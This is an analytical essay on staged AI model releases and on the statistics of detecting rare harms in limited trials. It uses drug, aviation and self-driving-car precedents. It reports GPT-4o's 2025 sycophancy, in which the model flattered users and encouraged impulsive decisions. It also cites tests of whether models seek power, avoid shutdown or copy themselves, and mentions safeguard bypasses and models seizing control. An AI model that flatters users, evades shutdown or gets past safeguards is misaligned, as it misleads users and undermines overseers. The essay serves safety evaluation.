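OpenAI divided the release of GPT-6 Astra by function as well as by user. On September 3, the model went first to vetted organizations in Daybreak, a program that gives them tools for finding security flaws and threats. Paying ChatGPT users and developers were to get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The launch version could do defensive work such as checking code for flaws, but OpenAI had blocked it from creating exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6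 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

Only a small group of alpha testers had access to all of Astra's cyber functions. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the group included the US government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure, but the company wouldn't name them. OpenAI planned to monitor how Astra performed for this group and expand access through a program called Daybreak Blue once the model had "the right calibration".

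Daybreak organizations got access only a few days before ordinary customers, which was long enough to reveal an obvious fault but hardly long enough for a trial. The alpha test was closer to a trial, although OpenAI did not define the right calibration numerically when it announced the plan. It could have started from its own tests of cyber jailbreaks, in which Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, leaving about one in twelve for other safeguards to catch. OpenAI also expected those safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work. Exit criteria could have capped both the share of misuse that gets past every safeguard and the share of harmless tasks that the safeguards stop. OpenAI does not appear to have published what the alpha testers found.

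Google has disclosed even less about Gemini 4 Argon. The company announced the model on September 30 with restricted access at first, according to Business Today's "Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks", and Google Cloud has listed it as available in a monthly product summary. Google also runs an early-access program for defenders. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* gives priority to governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services, and Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* also lists trusted cloud customers and security companies. But Google does not appear to have published who used Argon first, what it learned from them or what it required before widening access.

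### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A trial can also measure the wrong thing, even when it includes the right people. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and also encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests the company ran before releasing the update. The standard evaluations looked good. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which compare the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of other users, and the people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluations and A/B tests than to the testers'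 impressions and released the update.

By Sunday, April 27, two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A bigger A/B test probably wouldn't have helped. The model's fault was that it pleased users too much, so their approval was a poor measure of the problem, and testing more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. OpenAI had also made the problem worse during training by rewarding the model for answers that earned a thumbs-up. Its early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own may together have caused the sycophancy. A trial therefore has to test the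 final model with all its changes combined.

OpenAI responded by allowing concerns about behavior to block a release even when the A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional alpha phase for some updates, in which interested users could comment before launch. A regulator could go further and require the developer to answer every expert tester's objection in writing before widening the release. This would take little effort, and in April 2025 it might have made OpenAI investigate why its testers were uneasy.

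### How early users differ from the public

GPT-4o's early testers were at least users of the product. Vetted organizations differ much more from the public, in three ways:

- *Intent.* Identity checks exclude most people who want to do harm, so the trial will contain little deliberate misuse.
- *Skill.* Security professionals can get more out of a model than most people can. They are also more likely to notice when it goes wrong and to stop it, so a trial may show more of its abilities and fewer of its accidents.
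- *Tasks.* A bank that searches its own code for flaws learns nothing about how the model advises a distressed teenager.

A simple model shows how much the difference in intent can matter. Let m be the share of sessions in which the user wants to do harm, a the rate of serious harm in those sessions and b the rate in all the others. The overall rate is

h = m × a + (1 − m) × b.

Suppose one in 100 malicious sessions causes serious harm, compared with one in a million ordinary sessions. If one in 1,000 public sessions is malicious, the public rate is about 11 harms per million sessions. If vetting reduces the malicious share to one in 100,000 during the trial, the trial's rate is about 1.1 per million. The trial would understate the danger by a factor of ten, and extending it would make the estimate more precise without correcting that error.

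Statisticians can correct for some differences between trial participants and eventual users by weighting. If software firms make up half the trial but a tenth of the eventual users, their results should count for a tenth of the estimate. But weighting can't correct for a group that is missing from the trial, and no responsible regulator would admit criminals, so testers have to stage attacks instead. A random sample of ordinary users could also join the trial, with the dangerous functions blocked, to show how the model handles everyday tasks.

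The regulator could sort vetted applicants into risk classes, each made up of applicants that have passed the same checks and could do similar damage with the model, and then admit participants at random within each class. If 300 hospitals qualify and the trial has room for 100, a lottery would prevent the developer from choosing the hospitals with the best security teams or the largest contracts. The other 200 would form a control group. After three months, the regulator could compare how many serious flaws each group had fixed and how many break-ins it had suffered. That would be better evidence of benefit than a count of flaws found, though it would apply only to hospitals that wanted to take part.

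The developer shouldn't choose who gets early access to a model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggests giving that job to a neutral "staged release board", which would bring in a wider range of uses. A board would also help testers report honestly, because those who depend on the developer for access may worry about losing it if they publish unflattering results.

### Is early access fair?

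Early access to a powerful model is valuable, and the organizations that get it are often already rich. Project Glasswing's launch partners included several of the world's largest technology companies and a major bank. In June, when Anthropic had admitted about 200 organizations, it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals would need advanced cyber tools. OpenAI made "democratizing access" to such tools part of its cybersecurity plan, which Dataconomy (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's narrower program. Even a short delay can cause resentment. TechRadar reported that OpenAI's chief executive apologized for a "messy rollout" after paying ChatGPT customers had to wait for Astra.

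The usual reply is that everyone benefits when defenders go first. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted the restriction because the software industry needed time to prepare. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, which protected people who had no access to the model. Anthropic expected many competitors to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so defenders had little time to use their advantage.

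This is a good argument for letting a hospital or a browser maker search its own software early. It doesn't justify giving a bank a head start on its competitors in financial analysis, so privileged access should cover only the functions that protect other people. It also doesn't justify admitting one qualified hospital before another. A regulator could admit all qualified hospitals in batches and draw lots for the order. Each hospital would then have the same chance of going first, and those still waiting would serve as the control group.

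## How rare a harm a limited release can detect

A limited release can end without a serious incident because the model is safe, or because too few people used it for a harm to occur. To tell which, a regulator needs enough exposure, meaning the amount of use in which the harm could have occurred. For a chatbot, it is convenient to measure exposure in sessions, where a session is one conversation or task.

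### The rule of three

Suppose a model causes a certain harm in a share p of its sessions, and each session is independent of the others. The chance that a single session passes without the harm is 1 − p, and the chance that n sessions all do is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the harm at least once is therefore

P(at least one event) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

After a clean trial, a regulator wants to know how high p could still be. Statisticians usually look for the rate at which a clean trial would have had only a 5 percent chance:

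(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. If an event does not occur in n independent trials, the 95 percent upper bound on its rate is about 3/n. "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) explained the rule to doctors. "Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred" (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) advises surgeons to remember it when they read about an operation with no complications, or when they have not yet had a disaster themselves.

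If 3,000 patients take a drug in trials and none has a particular side effect, the trials rule out only rates above about 1 in 1,000. A side effect that affects 1 patient in 10,000 would have a 74 percent chance of not appearing in the trials, and would harm about 100 of the first million people to take the drug.

A single event raises the upper bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. The bound rises less than one might expect, but even one event proves that the harm can occur, a possibility that a trial with no events cannot rule out.

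### From the trial to general deployment

If a trial of a million sessions produces no harmful events, the upper bound on the rate is still 3 per million. Suppose the model would handle 1.2 billion sessions a week in general deployment, or 2.4 for each of the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had in April 2025. A rate of 3 per million would then mean 3,600 harmful events a week. The true number could be far lower, or zero, but the trial can't show that.

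The next table shows how likely a million-session trial is to reveal harms of different rarity.

| True rate of the harm | Chance of at least one event in the trial | Events a week in general deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 sessions | Over 99.9% | 12,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 63% | 1,200 |
| 1 in 10 million | 10% | 120 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1% | 12 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.1% | About 1 |

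Developers can expand access in steps, but each step carries a similar risk. If a stage of n sessions is clean and the next stage is k times larger, the next stage may bring up to

k × n × 3/n = 3k

events on average. The n cancels out, so a tenfold expansion may bring up to 30 events whether the clean stage had a thousand sessions or a million. To keep this figure below one event, the next stage would have to be less than a third the size of the last.

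Expanding in steps still limits the damage. A developer that went straight from 10,000 clean sessions to general deployment could cause up to 360,000 harmful events in the first week. With tenfold steps, each stage could cause up to 30, and the developer could stop after the first event it noticed. A regulator could reasonably accept that risk if the harm were users losing their files, but not if it were successful attacks on power grids.

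For the worst harms, counting years makes more sense than counting sessions. Suppose a regulator wants to be 95 percent confident that a model in general deployment would cause fewer than one catastrophe a decade, or 0.1 a year. Setting 3/T equal to 0.1 gives T = 30, so the model would need 30 years of full use without a catastrophe. A limited release with 1 percent as much use per year would need 3,000 years.

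### Why a real trial excludes less

These calculations assume that the developer notices every event. If it notices only a share s of them, the upper bound becomes 3/(n × s). With a million sessions and one event in ten noticed, the bound is 30 events per million sessions, or 36,000 events a week in general deployment.

The regulator can estimate s by staging incidents and counting how many the developer finds. If the developer finds all 20 of 20, the same reasoning as before implies that it may miss up to about 14 percent of such incidents, so s is at least about 86 percent. That is enough for most purposes if the staged incidents are as hard to notice as real ones. A subtle flaw that the model adds to a customer's software is much harder to notice than an attack that sets off an alarm.

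Sessions aren't independent either, because people tend to use a model for the same things again and again. A hundred sessions in which one engineer checks the same code reveal less than one session each from a hundred engineers. Statisticians measure this with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if a user's sessions are unrelated and 1 if the first session reveals everything the others would. With m sessions per user, the effective number of sessions is approximately

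n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

If each user has 100 sessions and ρ is 0.1, a million sessions provide as much information as about 92,000 independent ones. If the same million came from ten times as many users with ten sessions each, they would be equivalent to about 526,000. A regulator should therefore prefer more participants to heavier use by each. Nobody can measure ρ for a harm that hasn't happened, so the regulator would have to estimate it from something more common, such as requests that the safeguards block.

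| What the trial is like | Upper bound per million sessions | Events a week it would permit |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sessions, every event noticed | 3 | 3,600 |
| Independent sessions, one event in ten noticed | 30 | 36,000 |
| 100 sessions per user with ρ = 0.1, every event noticed | 33 | 39,000 |
| 100 sessions per user with ρ = 0.1, one event in ten noticed | 327 | 392,000 |

For deliberate misuse, the number of people matters more than the number of sessions. Suppose one user in 10 million would use the model for a serious attack. A random group of 10,000 users would have about a 1-in-1,000 chance of including even one such person. If the model eventually had 1.2 billion users, about 120 of them would be attackers. Letting the same 10,000 people use the model for another year wouldn't help. The trial would need 30 million users to have a 95 percent chance of including an attacker.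 Vetting the participants would make it even less likely that one gets in.

The developer can also get a clean result by trying repeatedly. A model that causes harm in 3 sessions per million has only a 5 percent chance of completing a given million sessions without a harmful event. But if the developer may restart the count after every event and stop at the first clean million, it will finish after about 6.4 million sessions and 19 harmful events on average. The regulator should therefore count every session and event, including those before a restart.

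A new count is reasonable if the developer has changed the model, since the old sessions used a different version. The rules should then limit the number of attempts and require a longer clean run in each. To allow ten attempts and keep the overall chance of a lucky pass at 5 percent, the regulator would have to replace 3/n with about 5.3/n. Excluding a rate of 3 per million would then take nearly 1.8 million clean sessions.

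Comparisons with a control group need similar rules. If a developer tests a useless feature for a benefit five times, at regular intervals as the data accumulate and with a 5 percent chance of a false positive each time, it has about a 14 percent chance of finding a "significant" benefit at least once. A trial plan should therefore specify in advance how often anyone will analyze the results.

### Small increases in common harms

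The rule of three covers harms that people would recognize as caused by the product. A product can also increase the rate of a harm that already occurs without it, and even a large number of cases may not reveal the problem.

A well-known example is the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx), which the FDA approved in 1999. In November 2004, Sandra Kweder of the FDA told a Senate committee that about 5,000 patients had taken it before approval and that their data had not shown a higher risk of heart attack or stroke. An FDA reviewer had noticed in 1999 that heart attacks and similar events were more frequent with Vioxx than with a placebo, but thought that settling the question would take a large database.

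The evidence came from APPROVe, a trial of whether Vioxx could prevent polyps in the bowel. A committee that didn't know which patients had taken the drug checked every suspected blood-clot event, such as a heart attack or stroke. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2005) gives the results:

| | Vioxx | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,287 | 1,299 |
| Patient-years of follow-up | 3,059 | 3,327 |
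| Confirmed events | 46 | 26 |
| Events per 100 patient-years | 1.50 | 0.78 |

Vioxx roughly doubled the risk, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a 19 percent increase to slightly more than a tripling. No single heart attack could have shown this, because patients on placebo had them too.

A standard formula gives the follow-up each group needs for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two rates, r₁ and r₀:

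T ≈ 7.85 × (r₁ + r₀) / (r₁ − r₀)².

At the rates in APPROVe, T is about 3,450 patient-years, close to what the trial had. If 5,000 patients had taken Vioxx for an average of three months, or 1,250 patient-years, they would have had about 19 events, compared with 10 in a control group of the same size. A trial of that size would have had only about a 39 percent chance of finding a significant difference. If Vioxx had instead caused a disease that otherwise never occurs, with the same nine extra cases expected, doctors would almost certainly have seen at least one.

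Having few events also makes it hard to tell when a risk begins. A risk that is constant from the start can look delayed because it takes time for enough events to accumulate. According to NEJM Clinician, the higher risk in APPROVe became apparent late in the trial, which could suggest that short-term use was safe. But the final analysis of the trial (2008) found no substantial change in the relative risk over time and interpreted the data as compatible with an early increase, according to the trade publication Health Imaging.

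AI models could cause harm in a similar way. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a mental health crisis in any given month, and using a certain chatbot raises this risk by 10 percent. In a month-long trial, 10,000 users would have about 11 crises instead of 10. Detecting the increase with 80 percent power would take about 1.65 million users and a control group of the same size. With 1.2 billion users, the chatbot would cause 120,000 additional crises a month. Detecting a doubling of the risk would take only about 24,000 people in each group.

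### The same limit in software and self-driving cars

Engineers faced this problem long before anyone proposed trials for AI models. Designers of civil aircraft often have to meet a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate what a tester can conclude from a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. For an observer with no other information, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is

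t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 clean hours, there is therefore only an even chance of another 1,000. An even chance of a billion clean hours would require a billion clean hours of observation first. If the next stage of a release involves ten times as much use as all the use so far, the formula gives only a 1-in-11 chance that the stage will be clean. This is probably too pessimistic for AI, because the calculation leaves out the possibility that the model can't cause the harm at all.

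Finding and fixing faults doesn't get around the limit. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analyze, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold, from about 289 to 1,054 units, as testers found and fixed more faults, while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364. Testers find the frequent faults first, so the remaining ones are rare and take longer to appear. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of operation. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and testers can rule that out only by running the program for a long time afterwards.

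Testing many copies at once saves time, but not enough for aircraft software. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for more than 1.1 million years on average before failing, and 10,000 copies would need 114 years to produce one failure. They find that testing faster than real time can work for a system that rarely receives new inputs. A system that receives one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, would need only 16 days of testing.

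AI developers have an advantage here because they can run many copies of a model with simulated users and finish millions of sessions quickly. But Butler and Finelli point out that testers must also decide whether each output is correct, which can take longer than producing it. Simulated sessions also help only if the simulated users ask for what real users would.

Self-driving cars show how much real use a trial would need to detect a rare harm. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates that a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. By 2015, Google's fleet had driven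 about 1.3 million miles autonomously. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving by the same hundred cars.

Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, objects that such estimates of billions of miles rely on a statistical approximation that is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The objection doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from an exact formula, the same one behind the rule of three. Kalra and Paddock agree that a few million miles could be enough to measure more common outcomes, such as injuries.

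IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical software, recommends statistical testing but accepts that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

### Using earlier evidence

A regulator usually knows something about a model before the trial begins. Bayesian statistics gives a way to combine that knowledge, called the prior, with the results. In one simple version, the regulator treats the earlier evidence as b additional clean sessions, and the upper bound becomes

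3 / (b + n).

Suppose the previous version of a model had 10 million clean sessions in comparable use, and the new version has had 1 million. If the regulator counts each old session as a tenth of a new one, b is 1 million and the bound falls from 3 to 1.5 per million. If it gives the old sessions full weight, the bound falls to about 0.3 per million. The result therefore depends mostly on how similar the regulator thinks the two versions are. Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure the similarity of two programs, and similarity is no easier to measure for AI models. Giving the old sessions full weight would be hard to defend if the new version can do dangerous things the old one couldn't.

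A developer's good record is only limited evidence that its next model will be safe. If a company's last ten models were all safe, and we treat them as independent trials with an unknown chance of success, the estimated chance that the eleventh is also safe is 11/12, or about 92 percent. Littlewood and Strigini think even this kind of calculation is optimistic, because a new product may differ from the old ones in an important way. They also show that if testers want even odds that a system will survive a million hours, but can test it for only a thousand, they essentially have to believe it has those odds before they start.

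Still, ignoring earlier evidence can lead to poor decisions. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative" and objects to treating 95 percent upper bounds as estimates. Priors meant to express ignorance can also give conflicting answers. After a million sessions without the harm, one common prior gives an expected rate of 1 per million and another gives half that, or 1,200 versus 600 events a week.

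The sum of several upper bounds is also too pessimistic, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. Suppose a regulator looks for ten kinds of harm in a million sessions and finds none. Adding ten bounds of 3 per million gives 30 per million. But because no harm of any kind occurred, the rule of three gives a bound of 3 per million for all ten together. A regulator should use the bound to describe what a trial has ruled out, and a full probability distribution to weigh the risk against the benefits.

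### Near misses and stress tests

Another approach is to count a more common event that usually precedes the harm. Among human drivers, police-reported crashes occur 190 times per 100 million miles, or about 174 times as often as deaths. About 1.6 million miles without a crash could therefore show that a self-driving fleet crashes less often than people do. Those miles would also be evidence that the fleet kills fewer people, if one in 174 of its crashes were fatal too. But self-driving cars might avoid the minor crashes that people have and still fail in the kinds of situation that cause deaths.

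For an AI model, the regulator might count how often the model tries to exceed the user's permission. Suppose it makes 20 attempts in a million sessions, and one attempt in 1,000 leads to serious harm. The estimated rate of serious harm is then 0.02 per million sessions, or 24 cases a week in general deployment. The trial provides the number of attempts, but the one-in-1,000 figure has to come from simulations or past incidents. That fraction could rise as models become more skilled, and some harms may have no warning signs that anyone knows to count.

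Stress tests deliberately create the conditions for a harm. Suppose a harm comes only from malicious users, and 3,000 staged attacks all fail. By the rule of three, at most about 1 attack in 1,000 would succeed. If one session in a million is malicious, general deployment would bring 1,200 malicious sessions a week and at most about one successful attack. An ordinary trial would need about 3 billion sessions without a successful attack to establish the same upper limit.

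This improvement depends on the staged attacks being at least as good as real ones, although real attackers can learn from each other's failures. The regulator must also know what share of sessions is malicious. A developer could estimate the current share from its older public models, but the share could change quickly if criminals hear that a model is useful.

Stress tests work well for bridges because one that holds twice the usual weight will almost certainly hold the usual weight. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software usually fails because of an unusual combination of inputs rather than an excessive load, so a program that passes a difficult test may still fail an easier one. They consider stress tests more useful for finding faults than for measuring reliability.

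### Forecasting rare behavior from small samples

A language model may answer the same prompt safely 999 times and dangerously the next time. To get more information from each prompt, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the probability that the prompt produces a bad answer, even if the model has never given one. The paper calls this the prompt's elicitation probability. Evaluators can estimate it by sampling many answers or, for a specific answer, calculate it directly from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word.

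The method works in four steps:

1. Collect a sample of prompts, typically 100 to 1,000, and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten prompts with the highest scores, and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to estimate how dangerous the worst prompt would be in a much larger set.

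The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics for unusually large values such as record floods. If the worst prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance, the line predicts about 1 in 460 for the worst in 10,000 and 1 in 60 for the worst in 100,000. Before anyone has found a dangerous prompt, a developer could learn that one is likely to turn up.

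Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 prompts per substance written by another AI model. They made forecasts from as few as 100 prompts and compared them with results for up to 90,000 others. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. It was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that assumed a bell-shaped distribution of scores.

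A factor of ten is a wide margin, and some forecasts missed by much more. The average error was about a factor of 50, although the probabilities were so small that the average absolute errors stayed below 0.02. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that suggested useful instructions. Their predictions of whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75 percent of cases.

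They also tested whether different standing instructions, such as telling the model to act as a health assistant, would lead it to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the worst-case probability were more accurate in this test, with an average error of 0.05. But the model only answered multiple-choice questions, and it might behave differently when it can take real actions.

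The method can also estimate the total risk from many prompts that each look harmless. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, there is a 63 percent chance of getting at least one dangerous answer.

For a limited release, the developer could take a sample of participants' real requests and run each many times in a sandbox. That would reduce the dependence on artificial prompts and reveal risks that a single answer to each request would miss. But Jones and colleagues tested increases in scale of at most 1,000-fold. Going from a million sessions to a week of general deployment is a 1,200-fold increase, slightly beyond that range, while going to a year is more than a 60,000-fold increase. They expect the same line to work at larger scales, but consider it too expensive to generate the millions or billions of prompts needed to check.

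The forecasts also assume that future prompts resemble the sample and that attackers don't adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecasts during deployment, so that developers can notice when the most dangerous prompts are getting worse. A regulator could use those updates to pause an expansion before the first serious event. However, an attacker with a new method might cause harm before the method appeared in the data.

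## Harms that a larger trial would still miss

The calculations in the previous section treat a missed harm as bad luck: the trial could have revealed it, but there were too few sessions. Other harms need a condition that the trial doesn't contain. Let c be the share of trial sessions in which the condition holds, and q the chance of harm in such a session. The chance of seeing the harm at least once in n independent sessions is then

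1 − (1 − c × q)ⁿ.

A regulator can run more sessions to catch a harm whose conditions arise only rarely in the trial, but if those conditions never arise, a trial of any size has no chance of catching it. If a model can't make payments during the trial, the regulator will learn almost nothing about what it would do with a company's bank account from a million clean sessions, and no more from a billion. The rule of three still gives a bound on the rate of harm, but only under the trial's own conditions.

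### Harms that need wide adoption

If only one employer in a city uses a model to screen job applications, a qualified person whom the model rates badly can apply elsewhere. If every employer uses it, that person may not get an interview anywhere. The first employer's records would look the same in both cases.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated job markets in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews. When the firms used a mixture of models, about 20 percent got none. If all the firms used one model for the same job, they would interview the same people, and 75 percent of applicants would get no interviews.

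Buying models from different companies protects against shared errors less than it would if the models made mistakes independently. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common.

Some rejected applicants were probably unsuitable. Wide adoption also had benefits. In a second simulation, where each firm could hire only one person and applicants chose among their offers, those who found jobs got employers they liked better when every firm used the same model. A trial with a few scattered firms would reveal neither the exclusion nor this benefit.

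Shared errors can also cancel the advantage of using many agents. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) finds that ten agents running on the same model forecast about as well as 1.4 independent ones. The ten agents' prediction market was right 67.6 percent of the time, no better than a single agent at 70.2 percent.

A regulator could compare a new model's errors with those of models already in wide use. It would have to decide beforehand how much overlap to expect, since most models get hard questions wrong. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, shows that any measurement of excess agreement depends on that baseline and on which models and questions the researcher includes. The comparison also has to include models from several developers. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) distinguishes the failure of one dominant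 model from linked failures of several, and a regulator that reviews each model alone could easily miss the linked failures.

Partial adoption can distort even a well-run comparison. In the hospital lottery described earlier, 100 hospitals get a model that finds security flaws and 200 wait. If attackers move from the protected hospitals to those still waiting, the trial will show a large benefit even if the total number of break-ins stays the same.

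A trial can also miss job losses that become harmful only when most firms adopt a model. Suppose an occupation has a million workers, and firms that adopt the model cut their staff by a fifth. If firms employing 1 percent of the workers adopt it, 2,000 people lose their jobs, and many can probably find work at the other firms. If every firm adopts it, 200,000 people lose their jobs, and no firm in the occupation is still hiring as before.

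To detect such effects, a regulator could release the model to every firm in one region and compare that region with a similar one. The comparison would be rough because people and customers cross regional borders. It would also have to be quick, because AI adoption can be fast. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users within two months, and that weekly users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, doubled in roughly the first six weeks of 2026.

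### Many agents together

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) objects that developers test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. Errors that are tolerable in one agent may compound across a network, and agents that should compete, as in a market, may collude.

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) shows that a group can behave in a way that no test of its members would reveal. In the experiment, 24 agents, all copies of the same model, played a game. In each turn, two agents each picked one of ten letters, and both gained points if they matched. The agents remembered only their last five turns and didn't know they belonged to a group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group agreed on one letter within 15 rounds.

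Individual copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant preference among the letters in their first choice, but groups of copies settled on some letters much more often than others. The bias came from how the copies reacted to their experience. In a two-letter version of the game, copies with a certain history chose M 85 percent of the time, while copies with the mirror-image history chose Q only 45 percent of the time, and repeated play magnified this difference.

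Testing single agents a million times would not have revealed the groups' bias toward a letter, though that bias is harmless and these models are old. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends assembling all the agents in a sandbox, in the arrangement that customers will use, and letting them interact over many rounds. Developers can do this before any outsider gets access, but it is harder to reproduce the other companies' agents that the model will meet later.

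### Harms that appear after the trial

A trial of 10,000 people for 90 days and a trial of 820 people for three years both cover about 900,000 person-days of use. If network engineers who rely on the model gradually lose the ability to work without it over two years, only the smaller trial could reveal this. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes a similar danger in groups of AI systems, which may settle after a long time into a pattern that ends in collapse.

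Adding users to a 90-day trial wouldn't reveal harms that take years to appear. A trial of several years would, but the developer would probably have replaced the model by then. The regulator could instead let the release widen and keep following the original participants. It would also need to keep a comparison group of people who don't use the model, which becomes difficult once nearly everyone does.

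### Full access, new tools and new opportunities

An attacker who finds a way past a model's safeguards has a reason not to use it during a trial, because the developer might notice and block it. If the public version will offer 100 times as many targets of equal value, the attacker can expect to gain more by waiting as long as the method has more than a 1 percent chance of still working at release.

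Developers can quickly block a method of bypassing safeguards once they know about it. Fable 5 launched on June 9, 2026, after long tests of its safeguards, but by June 12 the US government had learned of a bypass that Amazon researchers had found. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocked it in over 99 percent of cases by the end of the month. Anthropic judged this bypass minor because weaker models could find the same software flaws. Someone with a more serious method would have had good reason to keep it secret until it was most valuable. Paying testers to attack the version the public will get reduces this problem, but a criminal may expect to earn more from a method than the reward for reporting it.

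Users can also give a model abilities it didn't have in the trial. If customers can switch 20 tools on or off, there are more than a million possible combinations, and a trial can't test tools that don't exist yet. Carpenter and Ezell add that companies that build products on a model may change its risks without having the expertise, money or private information to test the result.

Fine-tuning creates the same difficulty. A video generator might produce no sexual images of real people in a trial, but start producing them after its developer publishes the weights and someone trains it on such images. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) finds that developers of popular downloadable video generators rarely report how they deal with this risk. It suggests offering fine-tuning on the developer's own servers first, where the developer can monitor its use.

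A model may also behave differently when it has opportunities that a cautious trial withholds. Developers can safely observe a model only where misbehavior would do limited damage, but they need to know how it will behave where it could cause a disaster. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes" in *Giving AIs safe motivations*. If developers test the model by giving it a real chance to seize control of important systems, they run the risk they want to measure. The problem exists even if the model never recognizes a test, because it may get an opportunity to misbehave that it has not had before.

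Carlsmith doesn't think this makes the problem hopeless. He can be confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him, although his friend has never had a safe opportunity to try. Developers can also run far more experiments on a model than psychologists can on a person, and vary one condition at a time. But he expects safe tests to become scarcer as models improve. For example, a model good enough at manipulation may be dangerous even for testers to talk to.

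### When the first event is the catastrophe

Staging works well against losses that grow with exposure, but it can't contain a loss that a single use can cause. The example below compares two harms with the same average loss per session, using the earlier figure of 1.2 billion sessions a week in general deployment.

| | Frequent small loss | Rare catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per session | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 trillion |
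| Loss per event | $10,000 | $10 billion |
| Average loss per session | 1 cent | 1 cent |
| Expected events in a million-session trial | 1 | 0.000001 |
| Expected events in a year of general deployment | 62,400 | 0.06 |
| Loss if the developer stops after the first event | $10,000 | $10 billion |

If the developer notices the small loss and stops after the first event, it avoids almost all of the $624 million that a year of general deployment would have cost. The catastrophe will almost certainly not occur during the trial, so the release will go ahead. The chance of a catastrophe in the first year is then about 6 percent, and stopping deployment after one occurs can only prevent another.

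A small trial carries less risk than general deployment because it has fewer sessions in which the catastrophe could happen. But the clean result is almost no evidence of whether the catastrophe will happen later, so the full risk returns when the release widens. Some catastrophes hardly depend on the number of sessions. A thief needs to copy the weights only once. If one user makes a contagious pathogen with the model's help, it can infect people outside the trial.

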